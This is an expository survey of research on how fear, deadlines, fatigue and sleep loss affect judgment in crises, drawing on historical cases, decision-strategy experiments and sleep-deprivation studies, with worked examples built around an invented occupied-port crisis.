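| Person | What happened | When | Explanations other than fatigue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two of Kennedy's advisers, 1962 | Became passive and could not do their jobs | During the crisis | Fear |
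| Yitzhak Rabin, Israel's army chief, 1967 | Visibly overstressed, and temporarily relieved of his duties | Before the war | Nicotine poisoning, fear |
| Anthony Eden, British prime minister, 1956 | Near physical and emotional collapse | After the Suez invasion failed | Defeat, illness, drugs |
| Joseph Stalin, 1941 | A temporary depression | After Germany invaded | Shock, military disaster |
| Jawaharlal Nehru, Indian prime minister, 1962 | Mentally and physically incapacitated | After military setbacks | Defeat |
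| Gamal Abdel Nasser, Egyptian president, 1967 | Mentally and physically incapacitated | After military setbacks | Defeat |

Eden, Nehru and Nasser collapsed after things had gone wrong, so their collapse can't have caused the decisions that led to failure. Defeat is enough to explain a leader's despair, even if he is well rested. Their condition may still have affected their later decisions, including how to end the fighting or limit the damage.

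Stalin's case is similar in that his breakdown followed the invasion, but it came near the start of a long war, when even a brief withdrawal delayed urgent decisions. George says only that Stalin "evidently" suffered a depression. Shock is a likelier cause than exhaustion, because he broke down soon after a sudden attack rather than after weeks of crisis meetings.

The effects of crisis strain are hardest to separate from other causes in Eden's case. He had been in poor health since a gall-bladder operation went wrong in 1953, and he was taking stimulants during the Suez crisis. Illness can cause tiredness, stimulants can hide it and then disturb sleep, and a political disaster would have distressed even a healthy man. Anyone who attributes his behaviour to the strain of the crisis has to show how much of it would have happened without that strain.

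Rabin's case comes closest to supporting a theory of crisis fatigue. The confrontation had gone on for some time, his country had not been defeated, and he was still advising on whether and how to fight. But George leaves open whether Rabin was overstressed or suffering from nicotine poisoning. The two explanations may overlap, because an anxious smoker working long hours may well smoke more. If Rabin did, the crisis would have harmed him through the nicotine, and a night's sleep alone would not have been enough for him to recover.

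Drugs and alcohol can also impair people when there is no crisis. Kringlen reports that from 1975 to 1977 about 120,000 people in the American armed forces had direct contact with nuclear weapons. Each year the forces removed about 5,000 of them, roughly 4 per cent, for alcohol or drug abuse, delinquency or extremely deviant behaviour. Those years were politically quiet, but if the forces had removed a similar number during a confrontation, an observer might easily have blamed the confrontation.

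### Which failures leave a record

George warns against generalising from dramatic breakdowns. People who reach high office have usually had practice making hard decisions, and few of them collapse. When one does, colleagues notice and can act. Rabin's superiors relieved him, and the other members of Kennedy's group did the work of the two who had become passive. George rates the group's performance highly, so the breakdown of two members seems to have done little damage.

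Governments have similar protection when an official falls ill. James Forrestal, the first American secretary of defense, became severely mentally ill while in office. George cites a study of the case by Arnold Rogow, who observed that officials tend to reduce a sick colleague's authority while leaving him in his post, and that several people and agencies share most important decisions. Reducing a colleague's authority helps only if somebody realises that he is unwell.

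Dulled judgment is much harder to notice than a breakdown. In a hypothetical committee of twelve that has been meeting for ten days, one member breaks down in tears. The chairman sends him home, his deputy takes his place, and three people write about it in their diaries. The other eleven members stay, and each of them once accepts a doubtful report that they would have questioned on the first day. Nobody records these lapses because nobody notices them. A historian would later find one case of exhaustion in the record and conclude that the committee had dealt with it well.

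Tired members may not notice the effects on their own thinking either. They can still speak sensibly and sign papers while paying less attention to long-term consequences or falling back on a response that worked before. George lists both as effects of acute stress. Researchers have suggested watching for outward signs of harmful stress, such as flustered speech, irritability or faster talking, but he thought it would be very difficult to find signs that are reliable even for one known person. A tired person who is only slow and agreeable may show none of these signs.

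Journalists and official inquiries also investigate failures more than successes. After a defeat, they ask who was ill, drunk or asleep, while a group that got through a crisis safely despite confusion gets admiring memoirs. The surviving accounts therefore probably exaggerate how often exhaustion ends in collapse and how often collapse coincides with defeat, and probably understate how often tired people made small mistakes that happened to have no consequences.

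The comparative studies have trouble finding such mistakes for another reason. Herek and colleagues gave each crisis a single count of faults, which can't show whether the faults came on the first day or the tenth. To look for the effects of fatigue, a researcher would have to score each meeting separately and compare late meetings with early ones, preferably with a record of how much the members had slept.

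Esser and Lindoerfer, in a study that Esser includes in his review, coded statements from the official investigation of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart soon after its launch in January 1986. They counted statements that indicated groupthink and statements that indicated its absence. During the 24 hours before the launch, the ratio of groupthink statements to the others rose and then stayed high. Tiredness, the approaching deadline or growing commitment to the launch could explain the rise.

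## Laboratory experiments on time pressure and threat

Researchers can't separate the effects of tiredness from those of the deadline using the record of the *Challenger* inquiry. In a laboratory, they can vary threat and time pressure independently.

For a long time there was little such research. After the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Congress asked whether stress had affected the crew. According to Kowalski and Vaught (2001), in *Judgment and Decision-making under Stress*, four behavioural scientists told a congressional committee that almost nothing was known about how stress affects decisions. They nevertheless agreed that stress narrows attention and impairs judgment, though they could cite no data for the claim about judgment.

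### Threat without a deadline

Giora Keinan's 1987 experiment is the most direct test of whether fear alone makes people consider fewer options. Keinan gave 101 students multiple-choice analogies to solve on a computer, with no time limit. One group faced a controllable threat of electric shock, another faced an uncontrollable one, and the rest faced no threat. The computer recorded which answers each student looked at before choosing, and in what order.

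The threatened students were significantly more likely to answer before they had looked at every alternative, which psychologists call premature closure. They also jumped between alternatives instead of working through them in order. How students scanned the alternatives was related to whether they answered correctly, so these habits probably made their answers less accurate. It made no difference whether they could control the threat.

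According to a NASA review of stress research (2015), experiments before Keinan's had usually created stress by setting a deadline, so people might have skipped options because they ran out of time. Keinan gave students as long as they liked. His results therefore fit slightly poorly with the theory of Janis and Mann, who expect a disorderly search (hypervigilance) when people think time is short. But the students may still have had a reason to hurry if they thought that finishing sooner would get them away from the shocks sooner, much as ministers do when they want an ordeal to end.

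Because the experiment's analogy test supplies the options, it measures how many options people compare but not how many they would think of. The students also worked alone. Kowalski and Vaught describe what seems to be a companion experiment by Keinan and colleagues, which compared a threatened group with a control group and had the same result. *Decision making under stress* (2015) describes an experiment by Szymon Wichary, Jörg Rieskamp and a colleague that provides more independent support. They found that people under emotional stress limited their search for information, but left open whether this was a mistake or a sensible way to save effort.

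The most likely explanation is that worry takes up working memory, the small store in which people hold information while they use it. In one experiment that NASA reviews, people gave a speech and did mental arithmetic in front of an audience that seemed to be judging them. Afterwards, their working memory was worse than a control group's. In another experiment with the same procedure, the impairment faded at roughly the same time as the bodily signs of stress. Someone comparing six courses of action has to keep several of them in mind, so with less working memory available they will probably compare fewer.

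Studies disagree about who suffers most under pressure, so a president can't assume that the cleverest adviser will cope best. One study in NASA's review found that a large working memory largely protected anxious people on a demanding task. Another found that only people with a large working memory got worse at arithmetic under pressure, apparently because they normally relied on it.

Stress doesn't always make people perform worse overall. Kowalski and Vaught describe an experiment by Dörner and Pfeifer in which 40 people fought simulated forest fires for five hours, half of them with a disturbing noise in the background. Both groups did equally well overall. The people who heard the noise focused on the outline of the problem and made fewer mistakes in setting priorities, while the others analysed it in more depth and controlled their firefighting better. But NASA doubts that noise, heat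 and heavy workloads affect people in the same way as fear for their lives.

### How people adapt to a deadline

Deadlines are easier to create in a laboratory than fear, and researchers have studied their effects in more detail. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, gave 16 Duke University students 40 choices each. Each choice was among four gambles, each with four possible payoffs of up to $9.99. The probabilities and payoffs were hidden in boxes on a computer screen, and a box opened only while the student pointed at it. In half the choices, students had 15 seconds to decide, with a clock slowly disappearing in the corner of the screen. At the end, each student played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

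| Measure | No time limit | 15 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boxes opened | 35.0 | 16.7 |
| Total time spent looking (seconds) | 25.7 | 8.1 |
| Time per box (seconds) | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Share of time on the likeliest outcome | 37% | 40% |
| Order of search (−1 is one criterion at a time, +1 is one option at a time) | −0.22 | −0.28 |
| Accuracy (0 is random choice, 1 is always the best bet) | 0.62 | 0.48 |

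The students spent about a quarter less time on each box and gave a slightly larger share of their time to the most important information. They may also have shifted toward comparing all the gambles on one outcome before moving to the next, but this change was small and just missed the usual threshold for significance (p < .059).

An experiment with a single time limit can't show which of these changes came first. People may first hurry, then filter, and switch methods only when neither is enough, and the strength of the evidence for each change fits that order. But there is also some evidence that speeding up and filtering are alternatives. *The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making* (Maule and Summers, 2016) reports that in an experiment in 2000, people who did more of one did less of the other.

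In Payne and colleagues' data, the deadline had no effect on how evenly the students divided their time among the four gambles. They cut back on criteria but kept considering all the options. This doesn't fit neatly with Shapiro and Gilbert's proposition that hurried people consider fewer alternatives. But all four gambles were on the screen throughout, and glancing at each took almost no effort. In a cabinet meeting, options can be overlooked because nobody mentions them.

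The loss of accuracy was also temporary, and nearly all of it came in the first 20 choices. In the last 20, the students chose about as well in 15 seconds as they did with unlimited time, presumably because they had found a quick method that worked. Few ministers get that much practice with crises in so short a time.

Maule and Summers list other ways people respond to deadlines. Some fall back on habit. Threat rigidity theory predicts this response in people who feel threatened, but here a deadline alone had the same effect. Others carry on as if there were no deadline. In one experiment, the number of late answers rose as the time limit got tighter, and all of them came from the same subgroup of people.

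### Twenty judgments or four

The choice of method can decide which option wins. Suppose the committee from the invented case of the occupied port is comparing four options on five criteria. It weights the criteria by importance and scores each option from 0 to 10:

| Criterion (weight) | Air strike | Talks | Blockade | Sanctions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gets the troops out soon (3) | 8 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
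| Avoids a wider war (2) | 1 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Keeps the allies' support (2) | 3 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Can be reversed (1) | 0 | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Costs little (1) | 4 | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| **Weighted total** | **36** | **49** | **55** | **47** |

The committee needs 20 judgments to fill in the table, and the full comparison ranks the blockade first. If the committee is in a hurry and compares the options only on the most important criterion, it needs four judgments and chooses the air strike, which ranks last in the full comparison.

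The short method would give the same result as the full comparison if getting the troops out soon had a weight above 12.5, a little more than twice the combined weight of the other criteria. It fails here because the committee cares about several criteria at once.

Elimination by aspects does better. The committee rejects every option that scores below some minimum on the most important criterion, then repeats this with the next criterion until one option is left. With a minimum of 5, it rejects talks and sanctions in the first round and the air strike in the second, because of the risk of a wider war. This leaves the blockade after six judgments.

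The worst plan would be to start the full comparison and run out of time. If the committee scores one option at a time, from left to right, and has to stop after ten judgments, it will have examined the air strike and talks thoroughly, and it will choose talks without having examined the blockade.

Payne and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated ten decision methods on a computer, using 200 random problems for each of 288 combinations of conditions. They measured effort by counting elementary steps, such as reading a number or comparing two. They measured accuracy as

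(value of the method's choice − value of a random choice) / (value of the best choice − value of a random choice).

If the best option is worth 700, a random choice averages 500, and a shortcut picks an option worth 660, the shortcut's accuracy is (660 − 500)/(700 − 500), or 0.8.

With unlimited steps, full comparison has an accuracy of 1 by definition. When one criterion mattered far more than the others, looking at that criterion alone was about 90 per cent as accurate, with about 40 per cent of the effort. With a limit of 50 steps, the accuracy of full comparison fell to about 0.2 in one type of problem, while that of elimination by aspects fell only from 0.69 to 0.56. Elimination by aspects was the most accurate method at that limit in three of the four types of problem. Under a severe deadline, looking briefly at every option is better than studying a few carefully.

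This complicates using vigilance as a standard. A committee that tries to meet all seven of Janis and Mann's criteria in an hour may do worse than one that knowingly takes a shortcut. A later pair of experiments, *When time is money*, supports this when delay itself is costly. People mostly adapted well to the cost, but those who aimed to be accurate ended up with a lower expected payoff than those who aimed to save effort.

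The simulation, like the gambles, starts with a complete list of options and known weights. It therefore can't show how a deadline affects a committee that hasn't yet thought of a blockade, or one whose members disagree about whether allied support matters more than cost.

### Frightened and hurried groups

Members of a group hold different pieces of the relevant information and must share them before the others can use them. NASA's review concludes from many studies that members of teams under acute stress look for less information and share less of it, overlook social cues and often confuse their roles. They also use fewer channels of communication, as threat rigidity theory predicts. Hermann's simulation did not clearly show this, perhaps because its players were less frightened.

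In 1999, James Driskell, Eduardo Salas and Joan Johnston found that stress narrows people's attention socially as well as visually, so that team members think more about their own tasks and less about the team. An intelligence officer under stress, for example, may read every report that arrives but forget that a diplomat in the group needs one of them.

Deadlines also affect how far discussion can change a group's initial preferences. Janice Kelly and Steven Karau found that when members began with preferences based on partial information, time pressure could help or harm the decision, depending on what those preferences were. Haste does little damage if most members already lean towards the best option, but if the case for a better option is scattered among them, they need time to put it together. Kennedy's group leaned towards an air strike on its first day, so by this account an early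 deadline would have been especially harmful.

Arie Kruglanski and Donna Webster argue that deadlines and noise increase people's need for closure, which is their wish for a firm answer and an end to uncertainty. In their experiments, groups became more hostile to a dissenter as the deadline approached or when the room was noisy. Such hostility could produce something like groupthink among people who have no particular loyalty to one another. Doubts raised in the last hours of a crisis meeting could also meet the most hostility.

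Good teams can avoid some of the effects of time pressure. Kowalski and Vaught describe a study of military command teams by Serfaty and Entin, in which teams with a record of superior performance maintained it with a third of the usual time. Subordinates at first answered their commanders' requests, but as time grew shorter they sent whatever they judged the commander would need without waiting to be asked.

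This works only if the subordinate can guess correctly, which takes practice together. Similarly, Shapiro and Gilbert rated as well supported the conclusion that established groups manage crises better than ad hoc ones. Many crisis groups include people from different departments who have rarely worked together under pressure. A subordinate may also guess what the leader wants to hear, and so send a commander who favours a strike only the reports that bear on strikes. Serfaty and Entin's results show that teams can maintain their performance under a deadline, but not that they still consider as wide a range of options.

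### One good option, quickly recognised

Gary Klein, a psychologist who studied fire commanders, disputes the assumption that a good decision-maker compares options. In Klein's account of recognition-primed decisions, an experienced person recognizes a familiar kind of situation, and a suitable response comes to mind. The person imagines carrying it out and looks for another only if they foresee a problem. *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) collects research in this tradition, including a chapter in which Beach and Lipshitz argue that classical decision theory is the wrong standard for judging most human decisions.

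According to NASA, fire commanders and emergency doctors choose a course of action quickly, and they are often right. If so, a coder who marks a group down for surveying too few alternatives may be penalising expertise.

There is some evidence that expertise protects people from stress. In a flight simulator study that NASA reviews, stress made novice pilots fly worse but did not affect very experienced ones. On tasks unrelated to flying, both groups got worse by the same amount. Knowledge of flying therefore protected the experienced pilots, who were no calmer or tougher than the novices in general.

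That result helps show where the argument stops applying. Airline pilots practise engine failures regularly and usually handle real ones well. But where to land afterwards depends on fuel, weather and the aircraft's position, and nobody has rehearsed that combination. The pilot has to think it through when fear has already reduced their working memory. NASA found no definitive studies of how much pilots rely on recognition, and tests of a model that combined recognition with analysis had mixed results.

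Most decisions in an international crisis resemble the choice of where to land. A fire commander sees many fires and soon learns whether each decision worked, while a foreign minister may face two or three serious crises in a career and never learn what would have happened under the alternative. An ambassador who has dealt with the same government for twenty years may well recognise a bluff, but has no such experience for judging a plan to bomb air defences. Feeling confident is poor evidence that a judgement rests on relevant experience, because a false historical analogy also feels like recognition.

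### Failing to decide

Some people who face a dangerous decision choose prematurely, and others put it off until the good options have gone. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place of Geopolitically Sensitive Threats* calls this delay decision inertia, and attributes it to situations in which every option looks bad, the outcome is uncertain and the decision-makers expect to be held to account. It describes counter-terrorism simulations by van den Heuvel, Alison and Crego in which police officers had to decide whether to declare an incident "critical", which would trigger other organisations' procedures. When uncertainty was high, they commonly left the decision until the last minute. Some officers put decisions off and others referred them to someone else. Both are forms of defensive avoidance in Janis and Mann's theory.

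The officers had become preoccupied with being blamed and lost sight of the wider aims of the operation. Keinan's students were not accountable to anyone, which may be one reason they erred by choosing too soon.

People can also delay when they have no fear of blame. Kowalski and Vaught describe an experiment by Kerstholt in which people watched the changing fitness of a simulated athlete and had to prevent a collapse. Asking for information cost them money, and some apparent declines were false alarms. People tended to wait until the athlete's condition had worsened further, and kept buying information when acting would have been more efficient. Under more time pressure they processed information faster but used the same strategy, and the athlete collapsed significantly more often. A crisis can get worse while the group deliberates, as the athlete's condition could, whereas the gambles in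 Payne and colleagues' experiment stayed the same while the student thought about them.

*Between a Rock* also compares ten real incidents, chosen from 45 for their importance and publicity. In two of them, people acted quickly on a poor understanding of the situation. One was the 2005 killing of Jean Charles de Menezes by London police, who mistook him for a terrorist. In the Moscow theatre siege of 2002, planning was poor even without acute time pressure. The American officials who planned the raid on Osama bin Laden had time to gather more information, but this also meant they could have kept gathering it and never acted.

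Ten well-known incidents, selected and interpreted by the same people, can't show how common inertia is. Waiting is also sometimes right, as in 1995, when Russian leaders mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American missile and avoided a catastrophe by holding off until they knew more. The harm in the police simulations came from delaying after waiting had stopped being useful, which is usually much easier to see afterwards.

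Maule and Summers cite evidence that time pressure helps people overcome procrastination when they have many options. The same ultimatum might therefore rush one group into a bad choice but help another group that would otherwise fail to decide.

### From students to senior advisers

Anyone can learn most laboratory tasks in a few minutes, while most important decisions, as NASA points out, depend on expert knowledge. Ethical limits also keep laboratory threats mild. Senior advisers have more relevant experience than students, which should give them some protection against stress, but they also have far more to fear.

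Maule and Summers tried to find out whether experienced managers adapt to deadlines as students do. They asked 220 people, with an average age of 47, to describe a recent decision made under time pressure and how they had handled it. The managers reported six ways of adapting. Some said the pressure had made the decision worse, and others said it had been a useful challenge. These reports support the idea that professionals, like students, adapt to deadlines in different ways. They are weaker evidence about how time pressure affects decision quality, because the managers were judging their own decisions from memory.

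Evidence from airline accidents suggests that experts may face greater dangers than a short list of options. NASA analysed 212 errors by flight crews. Only 16 involved a poor decision or choice of action, while 50 involved misunderstanding the situation, 36 mishandling competing tasks, 36 forgetting to do something and 30 poor communication. Checklists supply many of a crew's options, and cabinets have nothing as complete. Still, if advisers under stress make similar mistakes, they may be more likely to misread what the other side is doing than to overlook a possible response, and may gain more from rechecking reports than from adding another option.

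The direction of the basic effects probably does transfer. Fear uses up working memory in anyone, and a minister with two hours can't make judgments that take two days. The sizes of the effects are unlikely to transfer, and so is the students' quick recovery, which depended on repeating nearly the same choice dozens of times. Advisers have one advantage over Keinan's students, since they can list all the options on paper and have someone make sure the group discusses each one.

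The experiments also don't reproduce the length of a crisis. Payne and colleagues' sessions took 30 to 45 minutes, and even the forest fires lasted only five hours. In the 2000 experiment that Maule and Summers cite, a deadline made people more anxious but also more energetic. The researchers thought the energy came from a short burst of effort, and that people who had to keep up that effort for long would become fatigued instead.

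## Experiments on sleep loss and judgment

Sleep researchers have studied longer-lasting strain, which the deadline experiments left out. Some keep volunteers awake for one or more whole nights (total sleep deprivation), while others limit them to a few hours in bed each night for days or weeks (sleep restriction).

Sleep restriction is more likely than total deprivation in a long crisis. A minister may miss the first night's sleep, but cannot stay awake for ten days and will more realistically get four or five hours in bed after the last meeting. Laboratories have nevertheless mostly studied total deprivation, partly because it produces large deficits sooner, as *Predicting and mitigating fatigue effects due to sleep deprivation* points out.

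### Two weeks of short nights

In 2003 Hans Van Dongen and colleagues compared partial and total sleep loss in 48 healthy adults aged 21 to 38. Some spent four, six or eight hours in bed each night for 14 nights, while others stayed awake for three nights. People who had four or six hours did progressively worse on every cognitive test, and those who had four hours did worse than those who had six. By the end, their deficits were as large as those of people who had gone up to two nights without sleep.

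In every group, the number of attention lapses rose almost in proportion to the hours people were awake beyond a limit of about 15.8 hours. Someone who sleeps four hours a night is awake for 20 hours a day, about 4.2 over the limit, so ten such days add up to 42 excess hours. Ten days with six hours of sleep add up to 22. Someone who gets up at seven, misses one night's sleep and goes to bed at eleven the next evening has been awake for 40 hours, 24 over the limit. Missing a second night brings the excess to 48. By this measure, ten days at six hours a night do about as much harm as one lost night, and ten days at four hours do nearly as much as two.

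The model describes lapses of attention, so it doesn't follow that ten short nights harm judgment as much as two nights without sleep. Moderate sleep restriction also may not keep making people worse. Belenky and colleagues, in *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (2003), gave 66 volunteers three, five, seven or nine hours in bed each night for a week. Lapses rose steadily in the three-hour group, but the five- and seven-hour groups slowed down at first and then seemed to level off.

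### Which abilities suffer most

Lim and Dinges, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables* (2010), combined 70 articles on people who had gone up to 48 hours without sleep. The effects below are in standard deviations, and a negative number means people did worse.

| Ability | Measure | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple attention | Lapses | −0.76 |
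| Simple attention | Reaction time | −0.73 |
| Working memory | Accuracy | −0.56 |
| Complex attention | Accuracy | −0.48 |
| Short-term memory | Recall | −0.38 |
| Processing speed | Speed | −0.30 |
| Reasoning | Accuracy | −0.13 (not significant) |

An effect of −0.76 means that the average sleep-deprived person scores at about the 22nd percentile of rested people. For reasoning, that person scores at about the 45th percentile, close to the rested average.

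Only 12 of the results concerned reasoning, so Lim and Dinges warn that they may have missed a real effect. They also left out tests of decision-making because these tests measured such different things that an average would have meant little.

A single short night seems to have similar effects. The European Sleep Research Society, summarizing a 2024 meta-analysis by Wüst and colleagues, *Impact of one night of sleep restriction on sleepiness and cognitive function*, reports that one such night makes people less alert but may not affect how well they do complex tasks, though fewer studies have tested those.

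### Good reasoning, outdated plans

Investigators concluded that sleep-deprived operators played a part in the Chernobyl meltdown, the grounding of the *Exxon Valdez* and the loss of *Challenger*, according to Ferguson's university news report, *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis*. Disastrous decisions by tired people are hard to explain if reasoning survives sleep loss.

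In their review *The impact of sleep deprivation on decision making* (2000), Yvonne Harrison and James Horne argued that people still perform well on logical tasks with fixed rules after a short period without sleep, apparently because the tasks are interesting and people try harder. Many of the tasks on which sleep loss has large effects are dull. But extra effort doesn't fully protect decisions that involve something unexpected, a new idea, a change of plan, a distraction or communication with others.

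In a 1999 experiment, ten people played a realistic marketing game once after normal sleep and once during 36 hours awake. Without sleep, they did as well as before on a test of critical reasoning. In the game, however, they kept making the same kinds of decision after the situation had changed, and lost a great deal of simulated money. A sleep-deprived official might correctly work out that a proposed reply is consistent with a treaty, but not notice that the other side's latest message has made the reply pointless.

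### The numbers that changed their meaning

Paul Whitney and colleagues at Washington State University designed a much simpler task to isolate this failure. In *Feedback Blunting* (2015), they studied 26 adults aged 22 to 40 who lived in a laboratory for six days. Half went 62 hours without sleep, and the other half slept normally. Everyone did the task at the start, after the two nights when half stayed awake, and after two nights of recovery.

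People watched a series of numbers on a screen and had less than a second to decide whether to respond to each one. The researchers had secretly marked some numbers as "go", meaning the person should respond, and others as "no go", meaning the person should do nothing. People could learn which were which only from the results, as they won pretend money for a correct response and lost some for an error.

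Then the researchers swapped the two sets without warning. Ferguson reports that rested people caught on after seeing 8 to 16 numbers, while sleep-deprived people had almost no success even after 40.

The sleep-deprived people had also been slower to learn the original sets. They had more lapses of attention, as expected, but too few to account for their failure to adapt to the swap, and their performance on a test of working memory was not significantly worse. Their skin also reacted less to wins and losses. Whitney and colleagues suggest that tired people may notice an error without feeling that it matters, or without connecting it to the choice they made.

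In a later experiment, researchers hid part of the information from rested people to imitate what someone misses during a lapse in attention. This did not reproduce the pattern seen after sleep loss, which is further evidence that inattention is not the whole cause. In another follow-up, people showed the same blunted response to feedback after only 30.5 hours awake, on a version of the task that relied less on working memory.

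*Temporary amnesia from sleep loss* offers the broader explanation that sleep-deprived people have trouble forming new links in memory, including the link between a choice and its outcome. People with amnesia also tend to reason well but have trouble using the results of one choice to make the next.

Results from other tests of flexible thinking are less consistent. In *The effects of sleep deprivation on cognitive flexibility*, a 2025 review of 17 studies, eight found that sleep loss made people less flexible, six found no decline, and two found some improvement. The results may differ partly because "cognitive flexibility" covers quite different tasks. Switching between two known rules when told to is easier than finding out from one's own mistakes that a rule has changed.

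In a crisis, the other side rarely announces that it has changed its policy. If a threat worked on the second day but provokes retaliation on the eighth, the committee has to infer the change from the retaliation. Unlike Whitney's volunteers, who had less than a second to decide, a committee has time to ask why the threat failed.

### Learning from wins and losses

People who sleep a few hours a night do not fail in the same way. Lim, Bennett and Drummond (2025), in *Sleep restriction increases reward sensitivity during sequential updating*, tested 36 adults after a week with nine hours in bed each night and after a week with five. On each trial, participants chose between two islands, one of which gave a reward 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent. The islands had a 10 per cent chance of swapping reward rates on each trial. Unlike Whitney's volunteers, the participants knew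 that swaps would happen, though not when.

After the week of short nights, people chose the better island as often as when rested. But the pattern of their choices had changed, which the researchers measured by fitting a learning model. In the model, a person updates their estimate of an island's value after each visit:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (result − old estimate)

The result is 1 for a reward and 0 for none. Rested people had a learning rate of 0.86 for rewards, so a single reward raised an estimate of 0.5 to 0.93. After short nights, the learning rate for rewards was even higher, so the latest reward influenced their estimates more. The learning rate for disappointments did not clearly change. People were also less consistent in choosing the island they currently rated higher.

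Two other experiments suggest that sleep loss makes people pay less attention to bad news. Gerhardsson, Porada and colleagues (2020), in *Does insufficient sleep affect how you learn from reward or punishment?*, tested 32 people after two nights of four hours' sleep, and their model showed weaker learning from negative feedback. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making*, kept 37 male students awake for 36 hours. The students still used good results but used bad ones less, and they took more risks. Many of the changes appeared after 15 or 20 hours awake, so they could affect a committee in the early hours of its first night.

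Lim, Bennett and Drummond think that their result and Gerhardsson's may have the same cause, because good news gained influence relative to bad in both experiments. This is plausible, but the experiments used different tasks and different numbers of short nights. If they are right, a tired committee would be too encouraged by the first sign that its policy is working.

### Old beliefs against new evidence

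In 2008, researchers in San Diego used two cages of balls to test how much weight tired people give to new information compared with what they already believed. Cage A held four green balls and two red, and cage B held three of each. A die roll determined which cage the researchers used. The 24 participants knew the odds but did not see the roll. They watched six draws, with each ball returned to the cage before the next, and then guessed which cage it was. A correct guess could earn them $12 and a wrong one $2.

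Suppose that cage A has a one-in-three chance of being used, and the draws give four green balls and two red. This result is 1.4 times as likely with cage A as with cage B, but B was twice as likely to begin with, so B is the better guess, with a 59 per cent chance of being right. Five green balls and one red are 2.8 times as likely with cage A, which makes A the better guess, with a 58 per cent chance. Someone who ignores the original odds would wrongly choose A in the first example, and someone who ignores the draws would wrongly choose B in the second.

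After about 23 hours awake, people gave less weight to the draws than they had when rested. Twelve people who did the task twice after normal sleep showed no such change. The sleep-deprived group still guessed correctly 67 to 68 per cent of the time, as before. They had given the draws too much weight when rested, so the lack of sleep probably offset that mistake.

By the same logic, a minister who overreacts to each morning's intelligence might overreact less after sleeping badly, but one who began the crisis with a false idea of the enemy would take longer to give it up.

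Lim, Boardman and colleagues (2024) only partly replicated this result in *Sleep restriction alters the integration of multiple information sources in probabilistic decision-making*, which reports two experiments using the same kind of task. Total sleep deprivation made no significant difference. Short nights made people rely less on new evidence in both experiments, but in one they also relied less on the prior odds. Neither kind of sleep loss made their answers less accurate.

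For the pattern of sleep loss most likely in a long crisis, there is fairly good evidence that tired people neglect new information, but weak evidence that this leads to worse choices, at least when people are given a list of only two possible answers.

### Thinking of new options

Almost no one has asked sleep-deprived people to come up with possible responses to a crisis and counted them. The nearest laboratory measure is verbal fluency, which is how many words a person can produce in a given category or with a given first letter. Harrison, Horne and a colleague found that young adults did worse at this after 36 hours awake, but were no worse at recognising things they had seen before. Lim and Dinges had planned to include verbal fluency in their meta-analysis, but found only three suitable articles.

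To find a new option, people often have to set aside the obvious one. The Hayling test measures this ability. People complete a sentence with a word that makes no sense in it, so they have to suppress the first word that comes to mind. In a 1998 experiment with 20 people, Harrison and Horne found that those who had been awake for 34 hours were slower and made more errors (effects of −0.84 and −0.59). *A meta-analytic investigation of the effect of sleep deprivation* (2025) found that sleep loss also moderately reduced people's ability to hold back a response on two standard tests, in which they have to refrain from pressing a button or stop themselves after they have begun.

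Together with the marketing game, these results make it likely that a sleepless group proposes fewer new options and returns more often to familiar ones. But the samples are small, and thinking of words is a very different task from thinking of a policy option such as a blockade. Most of the experiments also kept people awake for at least one full night, so they show little about the effect of a week of short nights.

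### Risk, fairness and moral dilemmas

Whether tired people take more risks seems to depend on the test. In the Iowa Gambling Task, players draw cards from four decks and gradually discover that the decks with the biggest wins lose money in the long run. *Impaired decision making following 49 h of sleep deprivation* (2006) reports on 34 people who played the game before and after two nights awake. After the sleep loss, they were worse at learning to choose the decks that make money. They may have been more willing to take risks, but they may equally have failed to learn from their losses.

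*Framing effect, probability distortion, and gambling tendency without feedback are resistant to two nights of experimental sleep restriction* reports an experiment in which 25 people made choices without feedback. Two short nights had no effect on their gambling, on how they treated probabilities, or on whether they responded differently to the same choice described as a gain or a loss. The participants were tired, with an average sleepiness rating of 7.6, compared with 4.2 after normal sleep.

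Sleep loss may affect attitudes to risk as well as learning, at least when people get no sleep at all. Lim, Bennett and Drummond cite an experiment in which a single night without sleep shifted people from avoiding losses to pursuing gains. Two short nights may not have this effect.

There is less evidence on moral choices. In 2007, William Killgore and colleagues gave 26 people moral dilemmas before and after keeping them awake for 53 hours. After the sleep loss, participants took longer to decide on the most emotional dilemmas, such as whether to kill one person with their own hands to save several, but not on the others. This suggests that they found the emotional choices harder, but it doesn't show that their judgment was worse.

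In *Bargaining and trust*, people who had been awake for 36 hours rejected unfair offers more often, though this cost them money, and were less willing to trust a partner completely. A leader this tired might reject a lopsided settlement that is still better than war. But being less trusting may be reasonable when an adversary makes a promise in a crisis.

### Tired teams and negotiators

Whether colleagues can make up for one another's tiredness depends partly on the task. Suppose that each of four advisers has a 70 per cent chance of spotting a false report when rested and a 50 per cent chance when tired. If only one of them needs to spot it, the group's chance of success falls only from 99 to 94 per cent. If each adviser has to check a different part of a plan and all four must get it right, the chance of success falls from 24 to 6 per cent.

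The first calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the advisers err independently and that whoever notices the error speaks up. Four advisers who were in the same meeting until three in the morning may all overlook the same thing.

The best evidence on how sleep loss affects people working together comes from negotiations. Halfmann (2022), in *Sleep Deprivation in Negotiations*, studied talks in which both sides can gain by trading concessions. In the invented case of the occupied port, one government might care most about the date of withdrawal and the other about which flag flies over the customs house. They can find a good deal only if each learns the other's priority. Halfmann expected tired negotiators to share less information, process it less well and miss such deals.

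In three experiments, 398 people in total either negotiated in pairs or watched a negotiation. Sleep deprivation had no effect on the quality of the agreements, and combining the three experiments gave the same result. Laypeople whom Halfmann asked had expected an effect.

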